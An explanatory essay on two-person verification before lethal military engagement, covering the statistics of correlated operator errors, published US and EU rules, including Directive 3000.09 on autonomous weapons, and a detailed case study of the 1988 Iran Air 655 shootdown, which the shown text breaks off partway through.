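# Two-person verification before lethal engagement and its effect on misidentification

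## What a second check before firing is and how much it can prevent

Two-person verification before lethal engagement requires a second person to confirm what a target is, or agree to the shot, before anyone fires. Armed forces use it to guard against misidentification, which means treating a friendly, civilian or neutral object as hostile, or a hostile one as harmless. The best-known misidentifications involve aircraft. Missile crews shot down the airliners Iran Air 655 in 1988 and Ukraine International 752 in 2020, and American fighter pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994.

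*Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, attributes 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to friendly fire. Medical records from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam suggest that friendly fire caused 12% or more of casualties, compared with the 2% or so that military writers had usually estimated. In a US Army breakdown of 58 direct-fire incidents from those three wars, misidentification caused 26%, poor coordination 45% and inexperience 19%. A flawless identity check would have directly addressed about a quarter of these incidents. It might also have prevented some of the others, since a navigation error leads to friendly fire only when someone aims at their own side.

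### From detection to launch

Suppose an aircraft is flying towards a missile battery. The battery's radar detects it, and the computer opens a track, which is a record of one moving object's position, speed, height and assigned identity. At first the identity is "unknown".

The crew next classifies the aircraft using IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that sends a coded question to the aircraft's transponder. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend, but an aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. The crew therefore has to identify enemies by other means, such as the frequency of the aircraft's own radar, its type, or its course compared with where friendly aircraft ought to be. Some of these inferences are unreliable. For example, crews assume that if one aircraft in a formation is hostile, the others are too, so they can mistake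 a friendly fighter chasing an enemy for a hostile aircraft.

*AFDP 3-01 Counterair* (2019), the U.S. Air Force's doctrine for countering enemy aircraft and missiles, calls this process combat identification and divides it into three levels: allegiance (friend, foe or neutral), platform type and intent. The characterisation of the object must be "sufficient to support an engagement decision", so the standard depends on the decision. Positive identification is the degree of certainty about a target that the rules require before an attack. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that this certainty must come from evidence that is present, such as a reply or a recognised radar signal, and never from the absence of a reply.

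The rules also determine how to treat an aircraft whose identity is in doubt. A US Navy crew defending an aircraft carrier in wartime treats an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or harmless, because a single attacker that gets through can cripple the ship. Fighter pilots defending a wide area, with more layers of defence behind them, assume that an unknown aircraft may be friendly until there is evidence that it isn't.

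Engagement authority, the right to order a weapon fired, belongs to a named post or level of command. In the American system, an area air defence commander runs air defence across a theatre and may delegate this authority to a control and reporting centre, which is a ground radar and command post. The U.S. Air Force notes that this centre may be the lowest tactical level allowed to engage when means of identification are scarce. The authority to identify a track can also be separate from the authority to fire on it. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, lists identification, commit and engagement authorities separately. The radar operator may therefore have no right to fire, and the person who can order fire may see the aircraft only as a symbol on a data link.

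The launch itself adds little error because modern weapons nearly always go where the crew aims them. The first shot is often fatal, so a crew that discovers its mistake after firing is usually too late. The crew has to correct the mistake earlier, during detection, classification or the decision to fire.

### Four kinds of second check

Strictly, a "two-person rule" means that an act cannot proceed unless two authorised people take part or agree. But people use the phrase for several arrangements, which differ in what the second person has to do and what kind of mistake that person can catch.

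Joint consent, as used with nuclear weapons, requires two people to complete a critical step. It protects well against a rogue operator or an accident, but it protects against misidentification only if the person consenting also examines the target. Two officers who verify only that an order is genuine can follow the procedure correctly and still destroy an airliner that was mistaken for a military target.

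In re-identification, a second person identifies the object again. This check can be independent or primed, and an organisation chart doesn't show which. It is independent if the second person doesn't know the first person's answer and, ideally, works from different information. It is primed if someone has already announced "hostile" and the second person only has to confirm it.

When a higher level must approve an engagement, the decision goes to whoever holds engagement authority. A headquarters can test the battery's identification if it has flight plans and other units' radar pictures that the battery lacks, but not if it has only the battery's verbal report. Similarly, artillery crews, though not the forward observer's superiors, often accept the observer's identification of a target by radio and cannot confirm it.

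A right to object leaves the shot with one person but lets others stop it. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a case from the 1991 war in which such an objection stopped an American unit from firing on its own side. The unit had just destroyed two Iraqi T-55 tanks when two more armoured vehicles appeared, moving the same way. Everything suggested that they belonged to the same Iraqi group. A tank gunner noticed on the thermal imager that they had the "hot wheels" typical of American infantry fighting vehicles, and called out to hold fire. They were American scouts, whom other units had reported as being behind. The gunner's evidence did not depend on that faulty position report.

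The rules also differ in what happens when the second person says nothing. The shot is stopped under joint consent or required approval but goes ahead under a right to object. An overloaded or timid second person therefore causes missed threats under the first two rules and wrong shots under the third.

### The arithmetic of a second opinion

The standard engineering argument for duplication is that if one component fails with probability 0.0001 over some period, two independent ones both fail with probability 0.0001 squared, or one in a hundred million. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how aviation regulators reason about backups, traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 proposed feeding the same information to several unreliable machines and accepting the majority's answer. The argument is attractive because the multiplication yields reliability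 figures far beyond what a laboratory could test.

The same sum applies to a firing decision. Say that the first operator wrongly calls a friendly track hostile with probability p, and that the second, faced with that error, wrongly agrees with probability c. The error survives both people with probability

p × c.

Everything depends on c, which is the second person's error rate on exactly those tracks that have already fooled someone. That is seldom the same as the second person's ordinary error rate. A simple model separates the two. Let b be the share of first errors whose cause also misleads the second person, and let q be the second person's own error rate on the rest. Then

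c = b + (1 − b)q.

If each person misidentifies one friendly track in fifty (p = q = 0.02) and they share no causes of error (b = 0), the probability that the second person errs when the first has is c = 0.02. Both err with probability 0.0004, a fiftyfold improvement over one person alone. If half the causes are shared (b = 0.5), c is 0.51 and both err with probability 0.0102, so the second check removes about half the errors.

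| Share of first errors with a shared cause (b) | Chance that the second person agrees (c) | Wrong identifications left per 10,000 friendly tracks | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no second check | – | 200 | – |
| 0 | 0.02 | 4 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 24 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 0.265 | 53 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 102 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 0.902 | 180 | 10% |

The benefit shrinks quickly when the two people share causes of error. If even one cause in ten is shared, six times as many errors remain as with full independence. When b is large, theską second person's skill makes little difference. At b = 0.5, a checker who never made a mistake of their own would reduce the figure only from 102 to 100, whereas cutting b to 0.25 would reduce it to 53. A service that wants a better second check should look first at where the checker's information comes from.

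A common cause is a single fault that misleads both checkers, such as a wrong entry in the database that feeds both displays. Downer gives a clear mechanical example. In June 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 produced a number too large for it to handle, shut down and passed control to its backup. The backup was identical, so it had reached the same result and shut down as well, and the rocket broke up. People can also share causes of error that are not in the equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that in training exercises, gunners who have just been under air attack are much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. Two operators in the same crew have been through the same attack.

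One remedy is to give the two checkers different inputs. U.S. Navy navigators compare a satellite position with bearings on landmarks, and agreement between the two is strong evidence that the position is right because few faults would cause the same error in both. A related U.S. Air Force principle for aircraft identification is that no single node should be the only channel for identification data. This guards against losing the data but doesn't by itself prevent one wrong label from spreading to everyone who shares the picture. Even different inputs never make the checks fully independent. Downer cites experiments in which differently designed backups were more reliable than identical ones, but less reliable than multiplying their individual failure rates would predict.

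Measuring b is also difficult. If the checkers are independent, the example gives four joint errors in 10,000 friendly tracks, so a realistic trial would need tens of thousands of tracks to confirm a rate that low. Planners usually have to estimate b from the causes of joint error they can think of.

### How people differ from spare parts

The model treats q as fixed, but in practice q depends on what the second person has heard, what the machine has displayed and who else is watching.

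Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid indicates instead of looking for other evidence. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), a study of control-room work, defines two kinds of mistake it produces. Operators make a commission error when they follow a wrong automated recommendation, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation did not flag it. If a computer labels a friendly track hostile and both operators rely on the label, the bias is a common cause of their errors and raises b.

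Priming has a similar effect, even when the sensors work properly. A second person who has heard the first operator call a target "hostile" tends to look for signs that fit. If the first operator was wrong, that error becomes part of the second operator's evidence.

Social loafing is reduced effort by people who know that someone else shares the task. Unlike mechanical spares, two operators are aware of each other, and Cymek and colleagues point out that this awareness alone breaks the assumption of independence. They cite the psychological explanation that people work at a shared task only as far as they expect their own effort to make a difference. When one diligent person could do the whole check, the first operator has a reason to relax as well as the second, so loafing may raise p along with q. Experiments are needed to determine how large these effects are.

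### Missed threats and lost time

Requiring two people to agree before firing prevents some wrong shots but also blocks some correct ones. If each person recognises a real threat 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both will recognise 90.25% of threats (0.95 × 0.95), so the share of threats missed rises from 5% to 9.75%. If their errors have common causes, the increase is smaller because they tend to miss the same threats, but the second check also prevents fewer wrong shots because they tend to make the same misidentifications.

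Letting either person authorise the shot reverses the problem. Two independent operators would then miss only 0.25% of threats but fire on 3.96% of friendly tracks instead of 2%. In political science, Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993, online 2013) bases a theory of organisational reliability on both type I errors (false alarms) and type II errors (misses), because an agency designed to prevent only one can't be called reliable.

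Which error matters more depends partly on how many of the tracks are hostile. If ten of 1,000 tracks are hostile, a single operator with the error rates above mistakes about 20 friendly tracks for hostile ones and misses 0.5 hostile tracks on average. Two independent operators who must agree before firing misidentify an average of 0.4 friendly tracks and miss about one hostile track, a trade few commanders would refuse. If 500 of the 1,000 are hostile, the second check prevents about ten wrong shots but lets nearly 24 additional attackers through, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what those attackers can destroy.

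The Office of Technology Assessment illustrates the general tradeoff with a curve. As precautions become stricter, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, and beyond some point total losses rise too. There is little evidence for real cases. Critics alleged that over-strict identification rules early in the 1991 air war let an Iraqi fighter escape that later shot down an American jet. The US Defense Department believed, but was not certain, that a surface-to-air missile had shot down the jet. American forces in that war controlled the air so completely that they could accept very restrictive rules, and they shot down none of their own aircraft.

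A second check also takes time, and an aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 7.5 kilometres in thirty seconds. A long-range missile crew may be able to wait that long, but the crew of a Vulcan, a short-range anti-aircraft gun, can't engage a jet until it is almost overhead. In air defence training, the crews with the shortest-range weapons make the most identification errors, so the crews who would benefit most from a second check have the least time for it. But the Office of Technology Assessment found that in many of the Gulf War incidents, the shooter fired quickly while in no imminent danger. In those cases, the delay for a check would have added little risk.

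### Can a second check make things worse?

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known case that adding a safeguard can reduce security. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he responded to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, warning that extra guards could leave the sites less secure. His argument has three parts. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long extracts from the paper.

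Adding components can introduce a common-mode error, "a fault that causes all the components to fail". An extra aircraft engine might keep the aircraft flying if others fail, but it might also explode. In Downer's simplified example, each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight, one failure in ten destroys the aircraft, and otherwise a single working engine is enough. The chance of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because a recruit might be working for the attackers.

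Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, another name for loafing. The third is overcompensation, in which people use up the added safety by taking more risk. His main example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, at first supported postponing the launch because cold might stiffen the rubber O-ring that sealed a joint. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second ring behind it, but the cold affected both rings. Other scholars blame pressure to launch, or an engineering culture that had come to accept known risks, so the example is not conclusive. Still, the managers considered the backup when they accepted a risk they had been about to refuse, and an officer who fires on a doubtful track because "someone else will check it" would be reasoning the same way.

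Design specialist Donald Norman added a fourth mechanism in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). If a precaution gets in the way of the job, the most dedicated workers will bypass it, for example by propping open a locked door. Norman also cited the Genesis spacecraft, which crashed after more than 100 people had taken part in reviews that missed switches apparently installed upside down. He suspected that having so many reviewers made each one less careful, but nobody tested this.

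The replies mostly accept these mechanisms but dispute their strength. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) reworked Sagan's calculation, which assumed that one guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that six guards achieve nothing. Bunn changed only one assumption, multiplying effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard instead of subtracting 0.15, and it no longer fell to zero. No public data showed which assumption was more accurate.

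The start of those curves matters most for a second check before firing. A guard working alone succeeds 75% of the time. If any one guard is enough to stop an attack, two fully independent guards would succeed 94% of the time. With shirking, two succeed 84% of the time on Sagan's assumption and 87% on Bunn's. Even on Sagan's more pessimistic assumption, shirking reduces the gain from a second guard but doesn't cancel it, and the success rate doesn't start to fall until a third is added.

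Suppose the first operator in the two-operator example grows careless because a second will look. If the two share half their causes of error, the first operator's error rate would have to rise from 2% to more than 3.9% before the pair did worse than one careful person. If they share nine-tenths, a rise to a little over 2.2% would be enough. Backfiring is therefore a realistic danger mainly where the second check would have prevented few errors anyway.

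Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of a growing guard force, in *How a System Backfires* (2007), supports this. Common-mode error made added guards counterproductive, while shirking mostly wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. These results depend partly on the model's assumptions, including a fixed capacity to supervise guards and a chance of infiltration that rises with their number. *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* uses reliability mathematics to reach a compatible conclusion, that how much duplication is worth having depends on how common shared causes of failure are.

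Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought the case against redundancy was overstated, and distinguished two kinds of linked failure that need different remedies. In a cascading failure, the first failure causes the second, while in a common-external-cause failure, something external causes both. If a second operator says "hostile" because the first one did, the failure is cascading, and withholding the first answer until the second operator has answered would help. If both operators read the same false label, the failure has a common external cause. Separating them would not help, and one of them needs a different source of information.

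Bunn also observed that some safeguards require extra people, since a guard force that is too small can't put two people on every critical task. Bunn proposed using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage to test whether extra guards help. But guards in a mock attack know they are being watched, and shirking is the behaviour most likely to disappear then.

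## Written rules that require two people

Under most written military rules that require two people, the second person verifies something other than the target's identity. The table compares the main American rules with one from European civilian law.

| Rule | Second person | What that person verifies | Separate judgement? | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear two-person concept | Another certified team member | That each act follows procedure | No, both watch the same act | Sabotage and mishandling |
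| Missile crew's code comparison | The other launch officer | That the launch order is genuine | Partly, but both use the same message | Unauthorised launch |
| Artillery firing data | A second soldier with another chart | Range and direction to the target | Yes, but from the same target location | Plotting mistakes |
| Close air support read-back | The controller who gave the details | That the aircrew received them correctly | No | Mishearing and mistyping |
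| Air defence authorities | Whoever may order the shot | That the rules permit it | Depends on that person's information | Unauthorised shots |
| Directive 3000.09 | None for each shot | – | – | Badly designed or tested weapons |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | A second trained person | Who a person is | Yes, but from the same computer match | Wrongful identification |

### Nuclear weapons

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out the two-person concept. Units mark "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must have passed a reliability screening, know the task's safety requirements and be able to spot a wrong or unauthorised act promptly. If one commits such an act, the other must step in at once. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if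 nobody touches it.

The instruction also rules out some pairings that would add little protection. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and a guard who controls entry to the zone can't count as the partner of someone inside it. Teams may depart from the rule when the weapon's safety rules allow it, or in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon. A war plan exercise doesn't count as an emergency.

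An "incorrect act" includes an honest mistake as well as sabotage, so the concept guards against human error, but only in handling the weapon. The second person checks the first person's actions against a written procedure, and the instruction does not require either of them to examine the target. Separate U.S. Air Force doctrine lists the concept alongside code-operated locks as a measure against accidental or unauthorised use. The concept also does not always require two people at the point of delivery. The instruction bars a pilot with interim certification from flying a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that a fully certified pilot may fly one alone.

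In missile silos, the equipment helps enforce the rule. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the crew must turn two launch keys that are too far apart for one person to reach within the short time allowed. In published accounts of Minuteman missile crews, before turning the keys, both officers copy the incoming launch order, open a safe that has a lock for each of them, and compare the code in the order with a sealed code inside.

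A forger would need the code, so a match is strong evidence that the order is genuine. But if a president ordered a launch after warning sensors mistook a research rocket for an attack, the codes would still match, and neither officer would know about the rocket.

### Artillery and close air support

Artillery crews come closer to an independent check, because two people work out the same answer separately. The US Army's *Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* (2016) describes how the fire direction centre, which turns a request for fire into settings for the guns, does this by hand. One soldier plots the target on a chart and reads off its range and direction. Another plots it on a second chart and compares the results. If they differ by more than a small tolerance, the two look for the mistake. At the gun, the section chief verifies the settings the crew have put on the sights.

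However, both soldiers start from the location that the forward observer sent. If the observer has selected a friendly vehicle as the target or misread a map, both charts will show the same wrong location. In the earlier model, the share of errors with a common cause is small for plotting mistakes and close to one for the observer's mistakes.

In close air support, aircraft attack targets near friendly troops under the direction of a controller, who is usually on the ground. Under the American joint manual *Close Air Support* (2019), the controller gives the aircrew the target details in a standard nine-line brief, and the aircrew must read back the target's elevation, location and any restrictions. For satellite-guided bombs, they read the coordinates from the aircraft or weapon system instead of from their notes, so the read-back also catches typing mistakes.

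A read-back is a primed check by design, since its purpose is to repeat what the first person said. Even a perfect read-back would have confirmed the wrong coordinates in an accident in Afghanistan in December 2001. The *Washington Post* reported the following March that an American controller had changed the battery in a satellite positioning receiver, which then displayed the controller's own position instead of the target's. The controller passed on those coordinates, and the bomb killed three American soldiers and several Afghan allies.

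The same manual provides a better check on identity for attacks in which the aircrew find the target themselves. The aircrew describe what they see, and the controller confirms that it is the intended target before clearing the attack. The two are looking from different places, so a mistake by one may be obvious to the other. The controller learns more when the pilot volunteers a detail, such as a red roof beside the vehicle, than when the controller mentions the roof first, which primes the pilot to say yes.

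### Air defence and rules of engagement

American air defence separates the authority to identify a track from the authority to engage it. This may involve two people in a decision, but it does not add a second identification. An officer who receives a track already labelled "hostile" may only have to decide whether the rules permit firing on a hostile track. Listing the authorities separately also does not guarantee that different people hold them.

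Self-defence can remove the need for a second person's approval. Under the unclassified part of the standing US rules of engagement, issued in 2005, unit commanders always keep the right and obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A crew that believes an approaching aircraft is attacking can therefore fire without outside approval, even if the aircraft is really an airliner.

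Some rules require a second opinion only if the first person has doubts. The card that American land forces carried in Iraq in 2003 defined positive identification as "a reasonable certainty" that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. Soldiers who lacked that certainty had to contact the next higher commander for a decision. This is a sensible use of a commander's limited time, but it works only if soldiers know when they are likely to be wrong, because those who are confident and mistaken won't contact the commander.

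Leaders also seek confirmation when no rule requires it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. The platoon's snipers reported seeing enemy movement through high-power scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

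The procedure looked strong, with two teams observing, a separate intelligence source and a leader who held the authority to fire. But the radio warning had given everyone the same expectation. If the machine-gunners had also heard the snipers' report, it would have reinforced that expectation before they made their own check. The account shows that several people can agree in good faith on a wrong target. Because it is one officer's memory of an event seventeen years earlier, it can't establish which of these influences mattered.

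### Does Directive 3000.09 require a second person?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, does not require a human to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023. From the start, one purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2012), and the directive pursues this mainly through design and testing.

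The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) mainly requires designers to make these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify what level is appropriate. A 2018 US government paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions within one weapon. On this reading, a commander might exercise enough judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon, without looking at each target it then attacks.

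The definition of an autonomous weapon supports that reading. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the revised directive kept the 2012 definition, which covers weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves once someone has activated them. Defining and regulating such weapons would make little sense if the policy prohibited that ability. Horowitz, who helped oversee the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials and commentators often wrongly say American policy requires a human "in the loop".

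Three provisions might seem to bring in a second person anyway:

- The directive speaks of "commanders and operators" in the plural. In practice a commander may authorise the weapon's use and an operator may activate it, but neither has to confirm the other's identification of a target.
- A weapon that can't complete an engagement as its commander and operator intended must stop or obtain more input from an operator. One operator can supply that input. The provision also works only if the weapon detects the problem, and a system that has confidently mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy will detect nothing wrong.
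- Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development. Before fielding, the approval of the under secretary for acquisition replaces that of the research under secretary.

The last of these does require several people to agree, but they approve a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone uses it. Although they can demand better sensors or more realistic tests, which may prevent many errors, they can't examine the particular aircraft on a crew's display.

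Several categories of weapons need ordinary approval but not the senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets. This second exemption is understandable because such attacks leave little time to decide.

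The directive does not require a second person to confirm a target, and for some weapons it does not require anyone to confirm each target. A commander can impose a stricter rule. Allied policies use similar language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies a number of people.

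There is a reasonable argument for concentrating on the stages before the decision to fire. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, even though people made the decisions to fire. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. From 2009 the NATO-led force did more work in advance, such as studying normal civilian activity in an area. CNA found that these changes reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the missions.

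That supports giving the person who fires better information. It is weaker evidence against requiring a second person, because the force made several changes at once and CNA did not compare them with a two-person rule. A crew facing an unexpected aircraft also has less chance to prepare than a unit planning a raid.

### The 2026 proposals

The directive's wording may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update it within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June and notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. That put the deadline in early September, which NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported, but no public replacement has been found. The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable systems that respect the chain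 of command but doesn't mention a second operator, so an update could satisfy it without requiring one.

Congress has considered more detailed requirements. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, a phrase that Liang says has lacked a clear definition. Human operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which would help in judging second checks because a check that works usually leaves no accident to investigate. In the summer of 2026 it was still uncertain whether Congress would pass the draft, and the House version left more to the Pentagon.

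The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a separate bill that U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June, comes closer to a second check. A weapon would need "independent review and analysis" by a designated commander, the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, before using force against "previously unauthorized targets". The bill's definitions don't explain what makes a review independent.

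The bill's weakness is that misidentifying a target may not trigger a review. If a weapon with permission to attack hostile aircraft wrongly labels an airliner hostile, the airliner appears to belong to an authorised group, so the clause on unauthorised targets doesn't apply. The bill also requires review before actions likely to cause an unintended engagement, but the weapon or its operator would first have to recognise that likelihood.

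### The European rule for biometric identification

European civilian law contains a much clearer two-person rule about identity. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies people by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. According to the Act's preamble, the rule exists because an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person concerned.

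The article specifies how many people must take part, what they must verify and what happens if they don't, but it is less strict about whether they work independently. The preamble allows the system's operator to be one of the two and suggests that automatic logs of their separate verifications could be enough. Both people also start from the computer's proposed match, so if the software has found a stranger who closely resembles the wanted person, the resemblance may mislead them both. A stricter rule would hide the first person's answer from the second, or give the second person different evidence, such as proof of where the suspect was at the time.

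The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. It also does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14(5) does not govern a missile battery.

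The Act originally set this requirement to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so the requirement may not take effect on the original date.

Time partly explains the contrast with weapons. Police officers can usually compare two photographs again before they arrest someone, while a ship's crew may have only seconds to decide whether to fire. But this doesn't explain why planned strikes have no similar rule, since staff may have hours or days to prepare them. After the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, a US Air Force inquiry recommended red teams in strike cells. Red teams are assigned to argue against the prevailing judgement, but they need not identify the target again.

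### Is there a general rule?

The fire command in a tank may be the closest American combat procedure comes to a routine second identification. The commander describes the target, the gunner answers "identified" after finding it in the sight, and the commander then orders the gunner to fire. Two people have looked at the target, often through different sights, but the gunner has already heard the commander call it an enemy tank and is primed to see one. The procedure is also specific to tank crews.

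No known public doctrine generally requires a second operator to confirm a track before firing. Published rules do require two people to handle a nuclear weapon, check a calculation or repeat coordinates, and they often reserve permission to fire for a higher post.

A two-person requirement could still exist in unpublished rules. Much of the 2005 standing US rules of engagement is classified, and commanders add further rules for particular operations. A ship or battery may also have its own unpublished standing orders. Investigators sometimes publish parts of these rules after a shootdown, along with evidence of whether the crew followed them.

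## Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

The US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. People on the cruiser, on a nearby frigate and at headquarters had chances to question the identification. The cruiser's computers held the airliner's correct altitude and transponder code throughout. Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

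American warships were in the Persian Gulf to escort tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi missile attack on the frigate Stark in May 1987, revised rules stressed that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. Intelligence reports had warned of an unusual attack around the 4 July holiday. Iran had also just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport.

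On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and another warship closed on the boats and opened fire at 10:13 local time. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule.

### From take-off to launch

The decision to fire was made in the combat information centre, the room where a warship's operators identify tracks and control its weapons. The table compares the recorded data with what happened there and on the radio.

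| Local time | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | An operator labels the new track "unknown – assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor looks at the airline schedule |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The supervisor reports a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | Headquarters agrees to an engagement; an officer says "possible COMAIR" |
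| 10:22 | 20 | About 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of descent begin late in this minute |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 | 12,370 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the launcher |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits |

The label "assumed enemy" came from standing guidance. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, said he would have this guidance corrected because it applied the label to "all" tracks originating in Iran. His covering letter is included in a less heavily edited copy of the Fogarty report. The airliner was therefore under suspicion before anyone had examined it.

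An identification friend or foe (IFF) reading made the label more specific. Civil and military aircraft can both reply to IFF queries in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 replied in Mode III with the code 6760 for the whole flight. But the identification supervisor also saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

Fogarty traced this reading to how the supervisor's equipment worked. The supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The track's symbol moved towards the ship, but a separate IFF readout kept accepting replies from the original range, at Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, and a military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the reply that the supervisor attributed to the airliner. The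 ship's main computer, which links each reply to a particular track, never recorded Mode II for the airliner's track.

The false reply seemed to confirm an earlier F-14 report that several operators remembered hearing from the ship's signals intelligence room. The staff there denied making one, but Fogarty thought they probably had, and pointed out that the others believed it in any case. The crew thus appeared to have two sources for the mistaken F-14 identification.

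The tactical information coordinator, who managed the picture of nearby tracks, then checked the aircraft's transponder again and received only a Mode III reply, which was correct but changed nobody's mind. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later argued that an attacker could use Mode III as camouflage or send no reply at all. That is true, but by this reasoning a civil reply counted for almost nothing, even though a military reply was taken as proof of a fighter.

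### Permission, an objection and the radio warnings

At 10:21 the captain's air-defence adviser told headquarters that the Vincennes would fire on the F-14 at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from a ship in port in Bahrain, agreed but told the cruiser to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link. His staff kept airline schedules in another office and had not plotted them in the command post.

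Fogarty lists three reasons why Less agreed: the crew of the Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14, they had reported that it was approaching, and Less had ordered a warning. The first two were the crew's conclusions and the third was Less's instruction, so his approval added a senior officer's consent but no evidence about the aircraft.

In the same minute, an officer in the combat information centre noticed the track slowly climbing through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. The officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, to Captain Will Rogers and the adviser. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The officer was right, had relevant evidence and spoke about three minutes before the launch, but no procedure required anyone to determine whether the aircraft was commercial before going on.

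Rogers held fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, although the adviser recommended shooting. The ship had detected none of the radar emissions that might identify a fighter.

Meanwhile, the ships sent radio warnings, five on the military distress frequency and four on the international one that crews were supposed to use for airliners. According to Fogarty, the Vincennes's warnings on the international frequency addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by its course, speed and altitude or position. They did not include its transponder code, which would have let the pilot know exactly which aircraft the ship meant. Fogarty judged that the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor that frequency.

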